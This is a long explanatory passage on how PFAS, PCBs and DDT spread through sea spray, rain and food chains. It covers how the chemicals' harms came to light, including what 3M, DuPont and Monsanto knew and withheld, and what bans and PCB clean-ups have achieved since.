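A breaking wave pushes air under the surface. As the bubbles rise, they collect PFAS, because one end of the molecule repels water and the other dissolves in it, which holds the molecule at the boundary between water and air. When a bubble bursts, it throws tiny droplets into the wind, and the PFAS go with them. Laboratory tests in *Global transport of perfluoroalkyl acids via sea spray aerosol* produced droplets with PFAS concentrations up to about 62,000 times those in the water below. A droplet with a radius of 5 micrometres stays in the air for about ten hours and travels some 330 kilometres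 if no rain removes it. One with a radius of 1 micrometre can stay in the air for a week and a half and travel about 10,000 kilometres.

Sha, Johansson and colleagues (2022), in *Sea Spray Aerosol (SSA) as a Source of Perfluoroalkyl Acids (PFAAs)*, tested outside the laboratory whether sea spray carries PFAS into the air. If it does, air with more sea salt should also contain more PFAS. Between 2018 and 2020 they drew air through filters at two places in Norway, usually for 48 hours per sample. They took 57 samples on Andøya, about 1.3 kilometres from open water, and 58 at Birkenes, about 20 kilometres inland. The correlation between PFOA and sodium from sea salt, where 1 would be a perfect match, was 0.77 on Andøya and 0.46 at Birkenes.

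The Andøya result is convincing. The PFOA result at Birkenes is less so, because it disappeared when the researchers put back the tenth of the samples with the most extreme ratios of PFAS to salt. Birkenes is closer to towns, where precursors from consumer products may obscure the correlation. The PFOS correlation was strong at both sites and persisted however the researchers treated the data.

To find out how much PFAS the sea releases back into the air, the same group took a spray chamber on an Atlantic cruise from about 50 degrees north to 50 degrees south and pumped fresh seawater through it. *Constraining global transport of perfluoroalkyl acids on sea spray aerosol* (Sha, Johansson and colleagues, 2024) reports that some PFAS were more than 100,000 times as concentrated in the spray as in the water. It estimates that the oceans put 49 tonnes of PFOA and 26 tonnes of PFOS into the air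 each year. About a quarter of the PFOA and a fifth of the PFOS land on the continents, mostly near the coast, and the rest falls back into the sea.

These totals could still change a good deal. The group's previous estimate for PFOS, from the Norwegian samples, was 96 tonnes, and nobody has measured PFOA and PFOS in the water of about half the ocean regions the calculation covers. But even the low end of the new range for PFOS, 15 tonnes, makes the sea its largest known source to the air, since published estimates for factories and precursors together come to no more than about 4 tonnes a year. For PFOA, the sea and the other sources are of similar size.

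### PFAS in rain

*Outside the Safe Operating Space of a New Planetary Boundary* (Cousins, Johansson and colleagues, 2022) reviews studies of four perfluoroalkyl acids, including PFOA and PFOS, in rain and snow around the world, using only samples taken and analysed since 2010. PFOA levels were lowest on the Tibetan Plateau, where the median was 55 picograms per litre. This was about 14 times the advisory level of 4 picograms that the EPA had announced in June 2022, then the strictest in the world. PFOS also exceeded its advisory level of 20 picograms in most places, but not in the Tibetan and Antarctic studies.

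The figure of "fourteen times the safe level" reflects how low the advisory was as much as how contaminated the rain was. The advisory level for PFOA, 4 picograms per litre, was below what laboratories could normally detect. The EPA's previous advisory had been 70 nanograms per litre for PFOA and PFOS combined, roughly a thousand times what the Tibetan samples contained. The binding limit the agency adopted in 2024 is 4 nanograms per litre for each, and the Tibetan rain is well below that too.

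Cousins and colleagues also argue that PFAS have crossed a planetary boundary, a limit beyond which pollution threatens the systems that people depend on. They consider it enough to show that rain exceeds health guidelines, without showing that anyone has become ill. That conclusion depends on how sound the guidelines are, but their more basic finding, that PFOA is present even in rain on the Tibetan Plateau, does not.

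Rain also carries PFAS into soil. In July 2018 the Dutch government ruled that soil moved by builders should contain no more than 0.1 micrograms of PFOS or PFOA per kilogram. One survey of soils around the world, sampled away from known sources, found medians of 0.47 for PFOS and 0.12 for PFOA, both above the Dutch limit. The rule halted 70 percent of Dutch building projects that involved moving soil, and the government relaxed it after builders protested.

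### How food chains concentrate the chemicals

Concentrations in remote air and water are tiny, but those in animals can be much higher. The increase begins in phytoplankton, the microscopic algae at the bottom of the food chain. PCBs dissolve poorly in water but readily in fatty material, so they move from the sea into the algae, where their concentration is about a million times that in the water, according to *Organic matter degradation causes enrichment of organic pollutants in hadal sediments* (Sobek, Abel and colleagues, 2023).

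Biomagnification is the further rise in concentration from each level of the food chain to the next. An animal burns most of the fat it eats for energy, but it cannot burn the PCBs or DDT dissolved in that fat. It gets rid of them only slowly, so they build up in its own fat as it keeps eating.

Antarctica has a short food chain, which makes the arithmetic easy to follow. Krill, small shrimp-like animals, eat phytoplankton, and Adélie penguins eat krill. Geisz and colleagues use a figure of 0.18 nanograms of DDT and DDE per gram of krill fat. The penguins at Cape Crozier had 262, or about 1,450 times as much. Their model of the process is

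dC/dt = uC_krill − kC

where C is the concentration in the penguin's fat, u is the rate of uptake and k is the share lost each year. It has the same form as the balance of releases and breakdown for the whole environment, with meals in place of factories. Geisz and colleagues took k to be 0.055, or 5.5 percent a year, from studies of Arctic seabirds. If the penguins have reached the level where gains equal losses, u must be about 80. In other words, each gram of penguin fat takes in, every year, the DDT from about 80 grams of krill fat.

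Geisz and colleagues chose u to match the 2006 measurements, so the model's agreement with them is not evidence that it is right. Its predictions for earlier years are a better test, and they were off by 34 percent for 1981 and 44 percent for 1964. Those errors are reasonable for such a simple model, but the model also shows DDT rising to a plateau, whereas the longer review found a peak in the 1980s and then a decline.

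PFAS build up in animals differently from PCBs, which dissolve in fat. The fluorinated chain of a molecule like PFOS repels fat as well as water. But PFOS and PFOA are shaped roughly like fatty acids, with a long tail and a charged head, and they attach to the proteins that carry fatty acids in the body, especially albumin in the blood and related proteins in the liver. Researchers therefore look for PCBs in fat and for PFAS in blood and liver, and a test that only measures how well a chemical dissolves in fat would miss the buildup of PFAS. Predators still accumulate PFAS, and Martin notes that fish is a main source of people's exposure to PFOS.

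People who eat high on the food chain take in more of all these chemicals. In the late 1980s researchers found that Inuit in the Arctic had surprisingly high levels of persistent pollutants compared with people in cities further south, although the Inuit had received little of the benefit from the chemicals. It was soon fairly clear that the reason was their traditional diet, which includes marine mammals that are themselves predators. Some researchers had suspected that the pollutants came from local military radar stations before the evidence for long-range transport built up, just as some had suspected a local source in Antarctica.

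### PCBs in the deepest trenches

PCBs have also reached the bottom of the ocean. They stick to dead algae and other organic particles, which sink. Trenches collect this material because it slides down their slopes, sometimes in large amounts after an earthquake.

Sobek and colleagues took sediment from five sites in and around the Atacama Trench, off Chile, at depths from about 2,500 to 8,085 metres. They found PCBs in all 50 layers they analysed. Some of those layers should have settled before industry made any PCBs, so burrowing animals or landslides had probably mixed the mud. Concentrations were 300 to 1,500 times lower than in the heavily polluted Baltic Sea. But per gram of organic carbon, they tended to be highest at the deepest sites, because microbes there consume the carbon and leave the PCBs.

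The animals are far more contaminated than the Atacama mud. *Bioaccumulation of persistent organic pollutants in the deepest ocean fauna* (Jamieson, Malkocs and Piertney, 2017) reports PCB levels in amphipods, small scavenging crustaceans, from two Pacific trenches. Amphipods from the Mariana Trench contained 147 to 905 nanograms of seven common PCBs per gram of dry weight, and those from the Kermadec Trench contained 18 to 43. The Mariana figures are thousands of times higher than any from the Atacama sediment. Some of that gap may reflect differences between the Mariana and Atacama trenches, but scavengers that feed on sinking carcasses would be expected to take in the PCBs those animals had accumulated.

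### Why nobody can collect them

Physical processes, not choices, carry the chemicals along these routes. A PCB molecule evaporates when its surroundings are warm enough, and a PFOA molecule sticks to a bubble because of its shape and charge. Neither behaves differently when a government bans it or a chemist looks for it. This makes the chemicals fairly predictable, which is why a model based on emissions, temperatures and chemical properties can reproduce where PCBs went.

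The chemicals are so dilute that knowing where they went is little help in getting them back. Recovering one gram of PFOA from rain on the Tibetan Plateau would require treating about 18 million cubic metres of water, enough to fill some 7,000 Olympic swimming pools.

Living things undo the dilution of these chemicals by concentrating them in their fat. At the concentrations that Geisz and colleagues used, a gram of DDT is spread through about 5,600 tonnes of krill fat but only 3.8 tonnes of penguin fat. The Australian Antarctic Division's *Pesticides found in penguin colonies* describes how Adélie colonies then concentrate the chemicals further on land, adding to the DDT and PCBs in the soil around them. Yet recovering a gram of DDT from the birds would mean killing thousands of them, and the krill would go on supplying DDT to the next generation. The sea and the rain contain too little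 in any one place to be worth extracting, and where concentrations are high, much of the chemical is inside animals and people.

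## Late knowledge: how the harms came to light after the spread

Wind, water and food chains had carried PCBs, DDT and PFAS across the world by the time most scientists learned what harm the chemicals could do. Knowledge can come late because no instrument can detect the problem, because nobody looks for it, or because the people who find it keep quiet. All three happened with these chemicals, though to very different degrees.

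### DDT and the eggshells

American government scientists had doubts about DDT almost as soon as the public could buy it. In 1945 researchers at the Food and Drug Administration reported that dogs stored DDT in their fat and passed it on in their milk. In 1946 Clarence Cottam and Elmer Higgins, biologists at the Fish and Wildlife Service, reported that spraying killed fish and, at heavier doses, birds. By 1951 chemists had found an average of about 5 parts per million of DDT in the body fat of 75 people from the general population. The scientists published all of this, but American use of DDT kept growing until 1959.

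Rachel Carson, a marine biologist who had worked for the Fish and Wildlife Service, gathered such findings in *Silent Spring* (1962). She described how robins died in large numbers at Michigan State University after the campus sprayed its elms. Earthworms ate the fallen leaves, and robins ate the worms. Carson also described bald eagles in Florida that had almost stopped raising young. She suspected insecticides but could not explain how they stopped the eagles from breeding. A panel of President Kennedy's science advisers largely supported her in 1963 and said the eventual goal should be to stop using persistent toxic pesticides.

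The explanation came from egg collections. Derek Ratcliffe, a British biologist, had noticed that peregrine falcons often broke their own eggs. He weighed shells that museums and hobbyists had kept, and divided each shell's weight by its length times its breadth to compare eggs of different sizes. In 1967 he reported that this index had dropped by about 19 percent in British peregrines, starting suddenly around 1947, soon after DDT came into general use. A year later Joseph Hickey and Daniel Anderson reported that shells had thinned by 19 percent or more in three American species of birds of prey whose numbers had collapsed, again starting in 1947. They also found that herring gull eggs with more chlorinated residues had thinner shells.

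Matching dates could not settle the question, because much else in farming changed after the war, so biologists ran experiments on captive birds. Stanley Wiemeyer and Richard Porter fed American kestrels a diet containing 2.8 parts per million of DDE, the main breakdown product of DDT, and reported in 1970 that the birds' eggshells became about 10 percent thinner.

The eggshells had been thinning for twenty years before anyone weighed them, mostly because nobody was looking for such a change. Toxicologists tested whether a dose of DDT killed an animal, but few asked whether its eggs would survive. A balance and a pair of callipers would have shown the thinning in the early 1950s, so a lack of instruments doesn't explain the delay, and secrecy explains little of it. Some of the delay in restricting DDT occurred because the people selling and spraying it mostly ignored early public warnings.

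### Jensen's unknown peaks

Doctors knew in the 1930s that PCBs could injure workers who handled them. Some developed chloracne, a disfiguring skin disease, and several died of liver damage after handling waxes that contained PCBs and related compounds called chlorinated naphthalenes. In 1937 Cecil Drinker, a physiologist at Harvard, described liver damage in rats that breathed vapours of such compounds. The evidence did not clearly separate the effects of PCBs from those of the other ingredients. It also concerned people breathing fumes indoors, which a factory could address with better ventilation, and nothing in it suggested that PCBs were turning up anywhere else.

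Sören Jensen, a chemist at the University of Stockholm, found that out by accident. In 1964 he began measuring DDT in Swedish wildlife with a gas chromatograph. This instrument vaporizes a sample and sends it through a long tube, where different compounds travel at different speeds. A detector at the far end records a peak as each one arrives. Detectors sensitive enough to pick up traces of chlorinated compounds had come into use only a few years earlier. Jensen's charts showed the expected DDT peaks and a series of others he could not identify.

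To find out whether the unknown substance was a pesticide, Jensen tested feathers from eagles that the Swedish Museum of Natural History had been preserving since 1880. According to New Scientist's *Report of a New Chemical Hazard* (1966), the earliest feathers containing it were from 1944. Jensen's later account gives 1942. Both dates are before Swedish farmers had DDT, so the substance could not be DDT or one of the similar insecticides that followed it. Jensen eventually identified it as PCBs. According to Martin, the work was slow partly because Jensen's blank samples were also contaminated and partly because he could not get pure PCBs for comparison.

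By December 1966 Jensen had found PCBs in some 200 pike from different parts of Sweden, in an eagle, and in hair from himself, his wife and their five-month-old daughter. He concluded that his daughter had taken them in with her mother's milk. Other chemists had detected PCBs in the air over London and Hamburg and in seals off Scotland. New Scientist wrote that PCBs were as poisonous as DDT, but that nobody knew what dose was dangerous. In 1968 PCBs leaked into rice oil at a factory in western Japan, and well over a thousand people became ill. Researchers have since attributed much of that illness to more toxic compounds that formed when the PCBs were heated.

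Monsanto had sold PCBs for nearly three decades without testing how long exposure affected health. After Jensen's discovery, it commissioned two-year animal studies from Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories. A court later convicted several of the laboratory's managers of fraud over tests of other products. In its defence, Monsanto says it did not know PCBs were harmful to people or persistent in the environment until the late 1960s, and then acted quickly, according to *Anniston, Alabama* by the advocacy group EWG.

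That defence is plausible for persistence and spread, which Monsanto would have struggled to measure before about 1960. It is weak for toxicity, given the sick workers and Drinker's rats. It is also hard to reconcile with Monsanto's conduct at Anniston. Documents from later lawsuits show that in 1966 the company learned that test fish died within minutes in a creek that received waste from its plant there, and that it did not tell the people living nearby.

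Most of the 37-year gap between the first commercial PCBs and Jensen's report can be attributed to the lack of suitable detectors. Once these existed, Jensen found PCBs within a few years, without looking for them. The lack of knowledge about long-term toxicity, however, was a failure to look, because a two-year feeding study on rats required no new detector. Secrecy mattered mainly after 1966 and mainly to people near the factories. American production kept rising until 1970, and Sweden banned PCBs in 1972, six years after Jensen's report.

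### What 3M and DuPont knew about PFAS

Very little about PFAS toxicity reached the public in the first fifty years of production. In *The Devil they Knew*, Gaber, Bero and Woodruff (2023) compared the published research with 39 internal documents from 3M and DuPont, dated 1961 to 2006. Their search for papers on PFAS toxicity up to 2002 returned 595 results, only 66 of them from before 1980.

The companies had started studying the chemicals' toxicity earlier. In 1961 DuPont's chief of toxicology, Dorothy Hood, reported that chemicals used in making Teflon enlarged the livers of rats at low doses, and advised staff to handle them "with extreme care". A 1970 DuPont memo described PFOA, which the company called C8, as highly toxic when inhaled and moderately toxic when swallowed. In 1979 DuPont's laboratory gave two dogs a single dose of 450 milligrams of a PFOA salt, and both died within two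 days.

In 1978, 3M gave monkeys PFOA every day for 90 days. All the monkeys on 100 milligrams per kilogram of body weight died, and so did three of the four on 30. Their bone marrow, spleens and lymph nodes showed damage, which suggested harm to the immune system. *Pediatric effects of forever chemicals may last for a long time* (Grandjean, 2026) notes that a review article published some of these findings in 1980. According to a 1992 doctoral thesis on 3M's workers, nobody had reported any follow-up. Immune effects later became the basis for some of the strictest limits on PFAS.

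In 1978 DuPont's doctor found that employees working near Teflon were nearly four times as likely as workers elsewhere to have raised liver enzymes. The company sent the samples to two laboratories, which found similar trends but defined "normal" differently. DuPont used the more permissive range and reported internally that there was no conclusive evidence of a work-related health problem.

Around 1980, 3M found that PFOA caused eye defects in the fetuses of rats. DuPont then looked at eight births among exposed employees, and two of the babies had defects of the eyes or tear ducts. DuPont moved women out of the exposed areas but told staff in 1981 that it knew of no evidence that PFOA had caused birth defects at the company. In 1982, after a second rat study gave less worrying results, it allowed women to return. Two cases in eight births are too few to establish a cause, but they were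 a good reason to tell the employees, who could then have decided for themselves whether to keep working there.

Gaber and colleagues conclude that the companies knew PFAS were toxic by 1970, forty years before public health researchers did. This probably overstates the gap, because it compares a 1970 memo about the toxicity of fairly large doses in animals with a 2011 public finding about disease in people who drank contaminated water. Independent researchers had been publishing animal studies that showed liver damage since the 1980s. Gaber and colleagues also estimate that industry found harm "at least 21 years" before public studies did, which might be a fairer figure. Their documents came from a lawyer who was suing DuPont, so they are unlikely to be a balanced sample of the companies' files. But the memos are genuine, and a more complete archive could hardly change the fact that the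 companies had results they did not report.

### Fluorine in ordinary blood

Outsiders had one early clue in 1968, when Donald Taves, an American researcher, reported in *Nature* that human blood contained fluorine bound in a form that fluoride from water or food could not explain. In the 1970s Taves and his colleagues found more of it in human tissue and suggested that it came from commercial products such as PFOA. When 3M tested its own workers, some had up to 1,000 times the background level.

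Measurement was an obstacle at this stage. Chemists could not reliably measure small amounts of organic fluorine in blood or tissue until the late 1970s, according to Grandjean, and could not identify individual PFAS at environmental levels until much later. This became routine with liquid chromatography, which separates compounds without vaporizing them, combined with mass spectrometry, which identifies them by their mass. Jensen's instrument would have missed PFOS, which hardly evaporates. Researchers can follow PFOA through an animal's body if it is radioactively labelled, but labelled PFOA was not commercially available until at least 1990.

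3M published one important result in 1980, when its medical director reported raised fluorochemical levels in the blood of plant workers and added that no ill health could be attributed to those levels. In 1998 the company told the EPA that it had found PFAS in samples from blood banks, which came from people with no connection to its factories. In 2001 the toxicologist John Giesy and his colleagues reported PFOS in wildlife around the world. By then 3M had announced that it would stop making the chemical. A DuPont lawyer summarized 3M's reason in an email: "it is too persistent in the environment and gets into our blood".

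Half a century passed between the first Teflon and the blood-bank report. For roughly the first thirty years, hardly anyone could have measured PFAS in the general population. During the last twenty, 3M and DuPont had the instruments, the exposed workers and the animal results, but they told regulators and the public little of what they found. Independent scientists bear a smaller share of the blame because they largely failed to follow up Taves's finding. I would blame secrecy for a large part of the delay only for PFAS, not for PCBs or DDT.

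### How lawsuits made the evidence public

Most of these documents became public through a lawsuit over a farm. In 1998 the Tennant family, who kept cattle near DuPont's plant at Parkersburg, West Virginia, sued the company, and the case gave their lawyer, Rob Bilott, access to its files. It showed that DuPont had put more than 7,100 tons of sludge containing PFOA on the property and into the Ohio River. Bilott later discussed what PFAS might teach people about AI on the Center for Humane Technology's podcast *Forever Chemicals, Forever Consequences* (2025).

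Since the 1970s, American law had required companies to tell the EPA about substantial risks from their chemicals. In 2004 the agency accused DuPont of failing to do so. DuPont settled for a $10.25 million penalty, then the largest civil penalty under American environmental law, and another $6.2 million for environmental projects. The total was less than 2 percent of the roughly $1 billion a year the company was earning from products that depended on PFOA.

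Bilott brought a second lawsuit on behalf of people whose drinking water contained PFOA. Under the settlement, DuPont paid for an independent panel of epidemiologists, the C8 Science Panel, to find out whether PFOA was making people ill. About 69,000 residents gave blood samples and medical histories. In 2011 and 2012 the panel reported probable links between PFOA and six conditions: high cholesterol, thyroid disease, ulcerative colitis, high blood pressure in pregnancy, and cancers of the kidney and testicles. DuPont and its successor later paid $670.7 million to settle more than 3,500 injury claims.

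In later reviews, the evidence for kidney cancer and high cholesterol has become stronger, while Grandjean now considers ulcerative colitis only a possible effect. Much of the panel's data came from a single point in time, which makes it harder to tell whether exposure preceded the disease. The study required a large population with unusually high exposure and blood tests that had been practical for only a few years, so nobody could have done it by reading company files.

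### The falling limit for PFOA

As the evidence accumulated, regulators lowered the amount of PFOA they would accept in drinking water:

| Year | Standard | PFOA, nanograms per litre |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | West Virginia guideline | 150,000 |
| 2009 | EPA provisional advisory | 400 |
| 2016 | EPA lifetime advisory | 70, for PFOA and PFOS combined |
| 2022 | EPA interim advisory | 0.004 |
| 2024 | EPA enforceable limit | 4 |

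The number falls by a factor of 37,500 from the first row to the last. This comparison comes from Scheringer and Cousins, who date the federal limit to 2025, but the EPA issued it in April 2024. They argue that such repeated revisions are typical of persistent chemicals and show that ordinary risk assessment is unreliable for them.

The public water supplies near DuPont's plant contained far less PFOA than the 2002 guideline allowed. The C8 panel therefore found its probable links between PFOA and disease in people whose drinking water met that guideline.

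But toxicology explains only part of the fall. The numbers are also different kinds of standard. An advisory estimates what is safe and has no legal force, while an enforceable limit must also account for what laboratories can measure and what treatment costs. The 2024 limit is therefore a thousand times higher than the 2022 advisory, even though the EPA set its long-term health goal for PFOA at zero. Agencies have also read the same evidence differently. *Guideline levels for PFOA and PFOS in drinking water* reports that New Jersey based its PFOS limit on harm to the immune system in animals, while the EPA declined to use those data for its own advisory. In 2022 the EPA did turn to immune effects, basing its new advisories on weaker vaccine responses in children.

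The limit of 4 nanograms per litre still stands, but utilities have until 2029 to meet it. EPA's *Proposed PFOA and PFOS Compliance Extension Rule* (2026), announced on 18 May, would keep the limits for PFOA and PFOS but let utilities request an extension to 2031. A second proposal would remove the federal limits on PFHxS, two other PFAS and certain mixtures. Neither proposal was final on 21 November, according to Jones's *EPA Rollback Plan for PFAS Drinking Water Standards* (2026). Utilities and industry groups are also challenging the 2024 rule in a federal appeals court, which heard arguments on 18 September, according to the Environmental and Energy Law Program's *PFAS in Drinking Water*.

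### Could anyone have known from persistence alone?

Some chemists think the persistence of these substances should have been warning enough. Manufacturers knew about this persistence, since they promoted both DDT and PFAS partly for their durability.

At the time, though, many people assumed that a chemical that reacted with nothing would do nothing in the body, and scientists generally regarded PFAS as biologically inactive until around 2000. Even if persistence is a hazard in itself, nobody could have inferred from it that DDE thins eggshells or that PFOA weakens the response to vaccines.

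People could have predicted that any harm discovered later would be slow to end, which was a good reason to look for harm early. Jensen drew this lesson in 1972. He pointed out that chemists had discovered both PCBs and mercury in nature by accident, and urged authorities to pay for "an unbiased search for pollutants at an early stage by systematic analysis".

Such a search would have found only what the instruments of the day could detect, so in 1972 it would probably have missed PFOS. It also would not have shown whether a chemical was dangerous. Jensen found PCBs in his daughter's hair without knowing whether they would hurt her. Even so, a laboratory responsible for explaining unknown substances in human blood would have had good reason to investigate Taves's fluorine in the 1970s, more than twenty years before 3M's report to the EPA.

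Nearly fifty years after Jensen's proposal, Martin found that governments had not carried it out. International networks monitored known pollutants, but no coordinated programme searched for new ones, and discoveries still came from accidents or from one researcher's hunch. Martin's own group was looking for fluorinated chemicals in polar bears when it came across previously unknown breakdown products of PCBs.

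The tools have become much better. Modern mass spectrometers can record thousands of substances in a sample without chemists having to choose in advance which to look for. By 2008 chemists could also use measured or estimated properties to screen lists of commercial products for likely POPs before anyone found them in wildlife. Those lists now cover about 350,000 chemicals. With PFAS, the remaining obstacle is often a lack of funding or permission for the search. In September 2026 two former EPA officials said that the Trump administration had stalled a survey meant to show which industries discharge PFAS in their wastewater, according to PBS News' *Trump administration stalled a survey of PFAS in wastewater* (2026).

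## Recall: what bans and clean-ups have achieved

By the early 1970s governments knew enough about PCBs and DDT to restrict them, and by the early 2000s they knew enough about PFOS and PFOA. Recalling a chemical involves stopping factories from making it, taking products that contain it out of use, destroying the stocks that pile up as a result, and removing what has already escaped. Stopping production brings nothing back, so it is not strictly recall, but the other tasks cannot be finished without it.

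The tasks get harder in that order because the chemical is in more places at each step. At least ten countries made PCBs, at least 114 used them, and the residues now reach from the Arctic to the Mariana Trench.

### Stopping production

Governments have come closest to success with PCBs. *Persistent Problem* (Melymuk, Blumenthal and colleagues, 2022), a review of how countries manage PCBs, names North Korea as the only country that still makes them. One registered DDT factory remains, in India, and the Stockholm Convention still allows the use of DDT against malaria.

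PFAS production has moved rather than stopped. Western companies gave up PFOS and PFOA under pressure from regulators, while output of other PFAS grew in Asia. Sharma and colleagues expect more factories to move and warn of illegal production. They cite the precedent of CFC-11, a gas banned by the Montreal Protocol. A global monitoring programme detected high emissions of it, which pointed to large-scale illegal production in China. PFAS would be harder to police because trade in most of them is legal.

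The European Union is trying to restrict nearly all PFAS at once. The law firm CMS's briefing *Support for EU-wide PFAS restriction with targeted derogations* puts the number of substances in the proposal at around 14,000. Companies make and use far fewer, a little over 1,400 according to the European Court of Auditors' *Der Ansatz der EU im Bereich PFAS ("Ewigkeitschemikalien")* (2026).

Five national authorities announced the proposal in July 2021. ECHA's risk committee adopted its final opinion on 2 March 2026, concluding that existing rules do not control emissions well enough (ECHA, 2026). The agency's committee for socio-economic analysis, which weighs costs against benefits, also supports a restriction. Blue Frog Scientific's *Universal PFAS Restriction* reports that this committee adopted its final opinion on 19 November. The European Commission still has to turn the opinions into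 law. Legislation is expected in early 2027, according to Boursorama's *Polluants éternels* (2026).

At the end of 2026, the broad restriction is still a proposal. Even after taking effect, it would let some uses continue for years under derogations, which are exemptions for uses without a good alternative. The risk committee wants companies that rely on a derogation to label their products, report their emissions and write a management plan for each site. Enforcement may be the bigger weakness. The auditors found that a third of member states do not check compliance with the PFAS restrictions already in chemicals law.

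A ban also achieves less if the replacement behaves like the original. Chlorinated paraffins replaced PCBs in many open uses, and since 2018 the Stockholm Convention has restricted the short-chain ones too. Some of the gases that replaced CFCs break down into TFA.

### Taking products out of use

The Stockholm Convention gave its members until 2025 to stop using PCBs in equipment. They are supposed to deal safely with everything containing more than 50 milligrams of PCBs per kilogram by 2028. This mostly means burning it in a high-temperature incinerator, although large volumes of weakly contaminated waste may go to specially engineered landfills or underground mines.

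About 1.3 million tonnes of PCBs became some 17 million tonnes of contaminated material, because companies diluted PCBs with other oils and careless handling contaminated more equipment and soil. More than 10 million tonnes of that material remained when Melymuk and colleagues wrote in 2022. They cite a UNEP finding that countries had eliminated only 17 percent by 2016, at about 200,000 tonnes a year. At that rate, eliminating 10 million tonnes would take fifty years. Meeting the 2028 target would have required eliminating about a million tonnes a year.

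The Stockholm Convention's totals look much better. As of 2020, countries had reported disposing of 581,240 tonnes and listed another 639,057 tonnes in their inventories. Together these fall within the range for all the PCBs ever produced, but they suggest that countries have located nearly everything only if both figures refer to pure PCBs. The Convention does not specify this, and it describes the first figure as waste. In addition, 42 percent of the national inventories that Melymuk and colleagues examined were partial or preliminary, and many covered only the transformers of the public electricity supply.

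In April 2025 the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which covers United Nations environmental talks, reported that both goals seemed out of reach, with only 30 percent of countries on track. Three years earlier, Melymuk and colleagues had estimated that at most 30 percent were on track, so either progress had stalled or nobody had updated the estimate. The treaty's members plan to review progress again at their next meeting, in 2027.

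Only 23 countries had fully met the standard for managing PCBs by 2022, and all but three of them (Nepal, Kenya and Micronesia) were rich or highly developed. Elsewhere, rules against PCBs have sometimes led owners to release them. In Malawi, people poured the contents of suspect equipment onto the ground before anyone could test it. Transformer shops in the Dominican Republic diluted their oil to avoid the disposal rules, then sold what they had drained off to illegal foundries. In Ghana, people put PCB oil in beauty creams, probably without knowing what it was. An owner who has to give up a transformer and has no affordable place to send the oil may well dump it on the ground.

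Governments have barely started to take PFAS products out of use. Firefighting foam is one of the few uses with its own rules. The EU covers it in a separate restriction, so its broad PFAS proposal leaves it out (AIHA, 2026). The Stockholm Convention bans PFOA but temporarily allows it in foams for the most serious industrial fires. At the 2025 talks, South Korea, with the EU's support, asked for more time because the foam already in tanks had proved difficult to replace. An Australian firefighters' union objected because its members handle the foam.

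### Canada, Czechia and the United States

Some countries have nevertheless removed nearly all the PCBs they knew about. Melymuk and colleagues compared inventories from three countries, converting the weight of oil and equipment into an estimate of the pure PCBs inside:

| Place | Earlier stock of pure PCBs | Later stock of pure PCBs | What the comparison covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toronto, Canada | 424 tonnes (2006) | 0.8 tonnes (2016) | Known equipment and waste |
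| Czechia | 460 tonnes (2005) | 2.8 tonnes (2016) | Known equipment and materials |
| United States | 770 tonnes (2006) | 776 tonnes (2020) | Registered transformers only |

The stock fell by about 99 percent in both Toronto and Czechia. The later Czech figure could be as high as 62 tonnes, depending on how concentrated the remaining oil is, but that would still be a fall of more than 80 percent. Melymuk and colleagues apply the Canadian result to all of Ontario, although they had an earlier inventory only for Toronto. The province still held about 32 tonnes, or 2.4 grams per person, the same as in the United States.

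The American result is much less reliable. Melymuk and colleagues describe it as a fall of about 3 percent, but their tonnages show a slight rise. Both figures come from the EPA's register of transformers, which misses many of them. It lists 20,130 for 1998 to 2018, while disposal records show that owners got rid of more than 180,000 in the same period. The register may also still include some that owners have scrapped. It doesn't record PCB concentrations, so the researchers assumed 60 percent for transformers registered before 2000 and 0.1 percent for later ones.

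NRDC's *Made in the USA*, a summary by one of the co-authors at an American environmental group, compares the 3 percent with the 99 percent to show how far the United States has fallen behind. It would be more accurate to say that nobody knows how much the American stock has shrunk. Not knowing is itself a serious failure for the country that made more than half the world's PCBs, because officials cannot collect equipment they don't know about.

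Deadlines seem to have made much of the difference. In 2008 Canada set dates by which owners had to stop using PCBs, with special attention to equipment near schools and hospitals. In 2015 inspectors found 89 percent compliance among 44 companies. EU law required Czech owners to decontaminate or dispose of large, heavily contaminated equipment by 2010. Both countries began with the most concentrated material, so the Czech stock of pure PCBs fell even as the recorded weight of contaminated material doubled, from about 3,000 to 6,092 tonnes, because officials counted more small items. American law sets no deadline for getting rid of PCBs, relies on owners to report what they have, and allows disposal in landfills that may leak.

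Toronto also had a relatively easy job because much of its stock was in the transformers of large downtown office towers, which inspectors could find and whose owners could pay. The inventories mostly omit PCBs in sealants and paint, which are much harder to trace. Germany estimated that its buildings and other open uses still held 12,000 tonnes in 2013 and released 7 to 12 tonnes a year. At that rate, about a tenth of a percent escapes each year, so most of the PCBs will still be in the buildings when they are demolished. Sweden has done the most to find and decontaminate such buildings.

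### The cost of destroying PCBs

Existing incinerators can destroy PCBs. Melymuk and colleagues report that the Global Environment Facility, an international fund, has put about $450 million into projects to eliminate 88,000 tonnes of contaminated material, of which 23,000 tonnes are already gone. That is about $5,000 a tonne, so eliminating 10 million tonnes at the same price would cost about $50 billion.

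This estimate is rough. It may be too high because the projects also paid for training and education, which might not be needed again on the same scale, or too low because the PCBs that countries have eliminated so far were probably the easiest to reach. Even if the true cost is twice as high, rich countries could afford it over ten or twenty years. So far, national governments and international agencies have paid for nearly all of the work, and PCB producers have contributed only through legal settlements.

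### How far pollution fell after the bans

The bans reduced PCB pollution, although much of the PCB stock remains. Martin reports that PCBs in the air around the Great Lakes fell by 3 to 10 percent a year between 1990 and 2003, halving every 7 to 23 years. In Germany, breast-fed babies' intake of PCBs and similar chlorinated chemicals fell by 80 to 90 percent between 1985 and 2003.

The decline has since slowed in many places. When a ban stops new releases, levels in the air and in short-lived animals can fall quickly. After that, they depend on reservoirs such as soil, lake mud and old buildings, which hold the chemical and release it later. A 2018 Arctic assessment, which Martin cites, found that PCBs and other persistent pollutants remain high in many top predators and may no longer be falling.

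Reservoirs also affect food from ordinary farms. Weber, Herold and colleagues (2018), in *Reviewing the relevance of dioxin and PCB sources for food*, examined why some German meat and eggs exceed EU limits for PCBs and dioxins, a related group of pollutants, when no obvious source is nearby. Free-range hens swallow 11 to 30 grams of soil a day, enough to push their eggs over the limit on soil that regulators had considered safe. In a Dutch survey of 60 small flocks, more than half the eggs were over the limit, with PCBs and dioxins contributing about equally. On one farm, pigs took in PCBs from paint flaking off an old tank. Laboratories have found such cases more often partly because the EU added PCBs to its limits in 2006, so the increase does not prove that farmland is becoming more contaminated. Average PCB levels in food and human milk have fallen since the 1990s.

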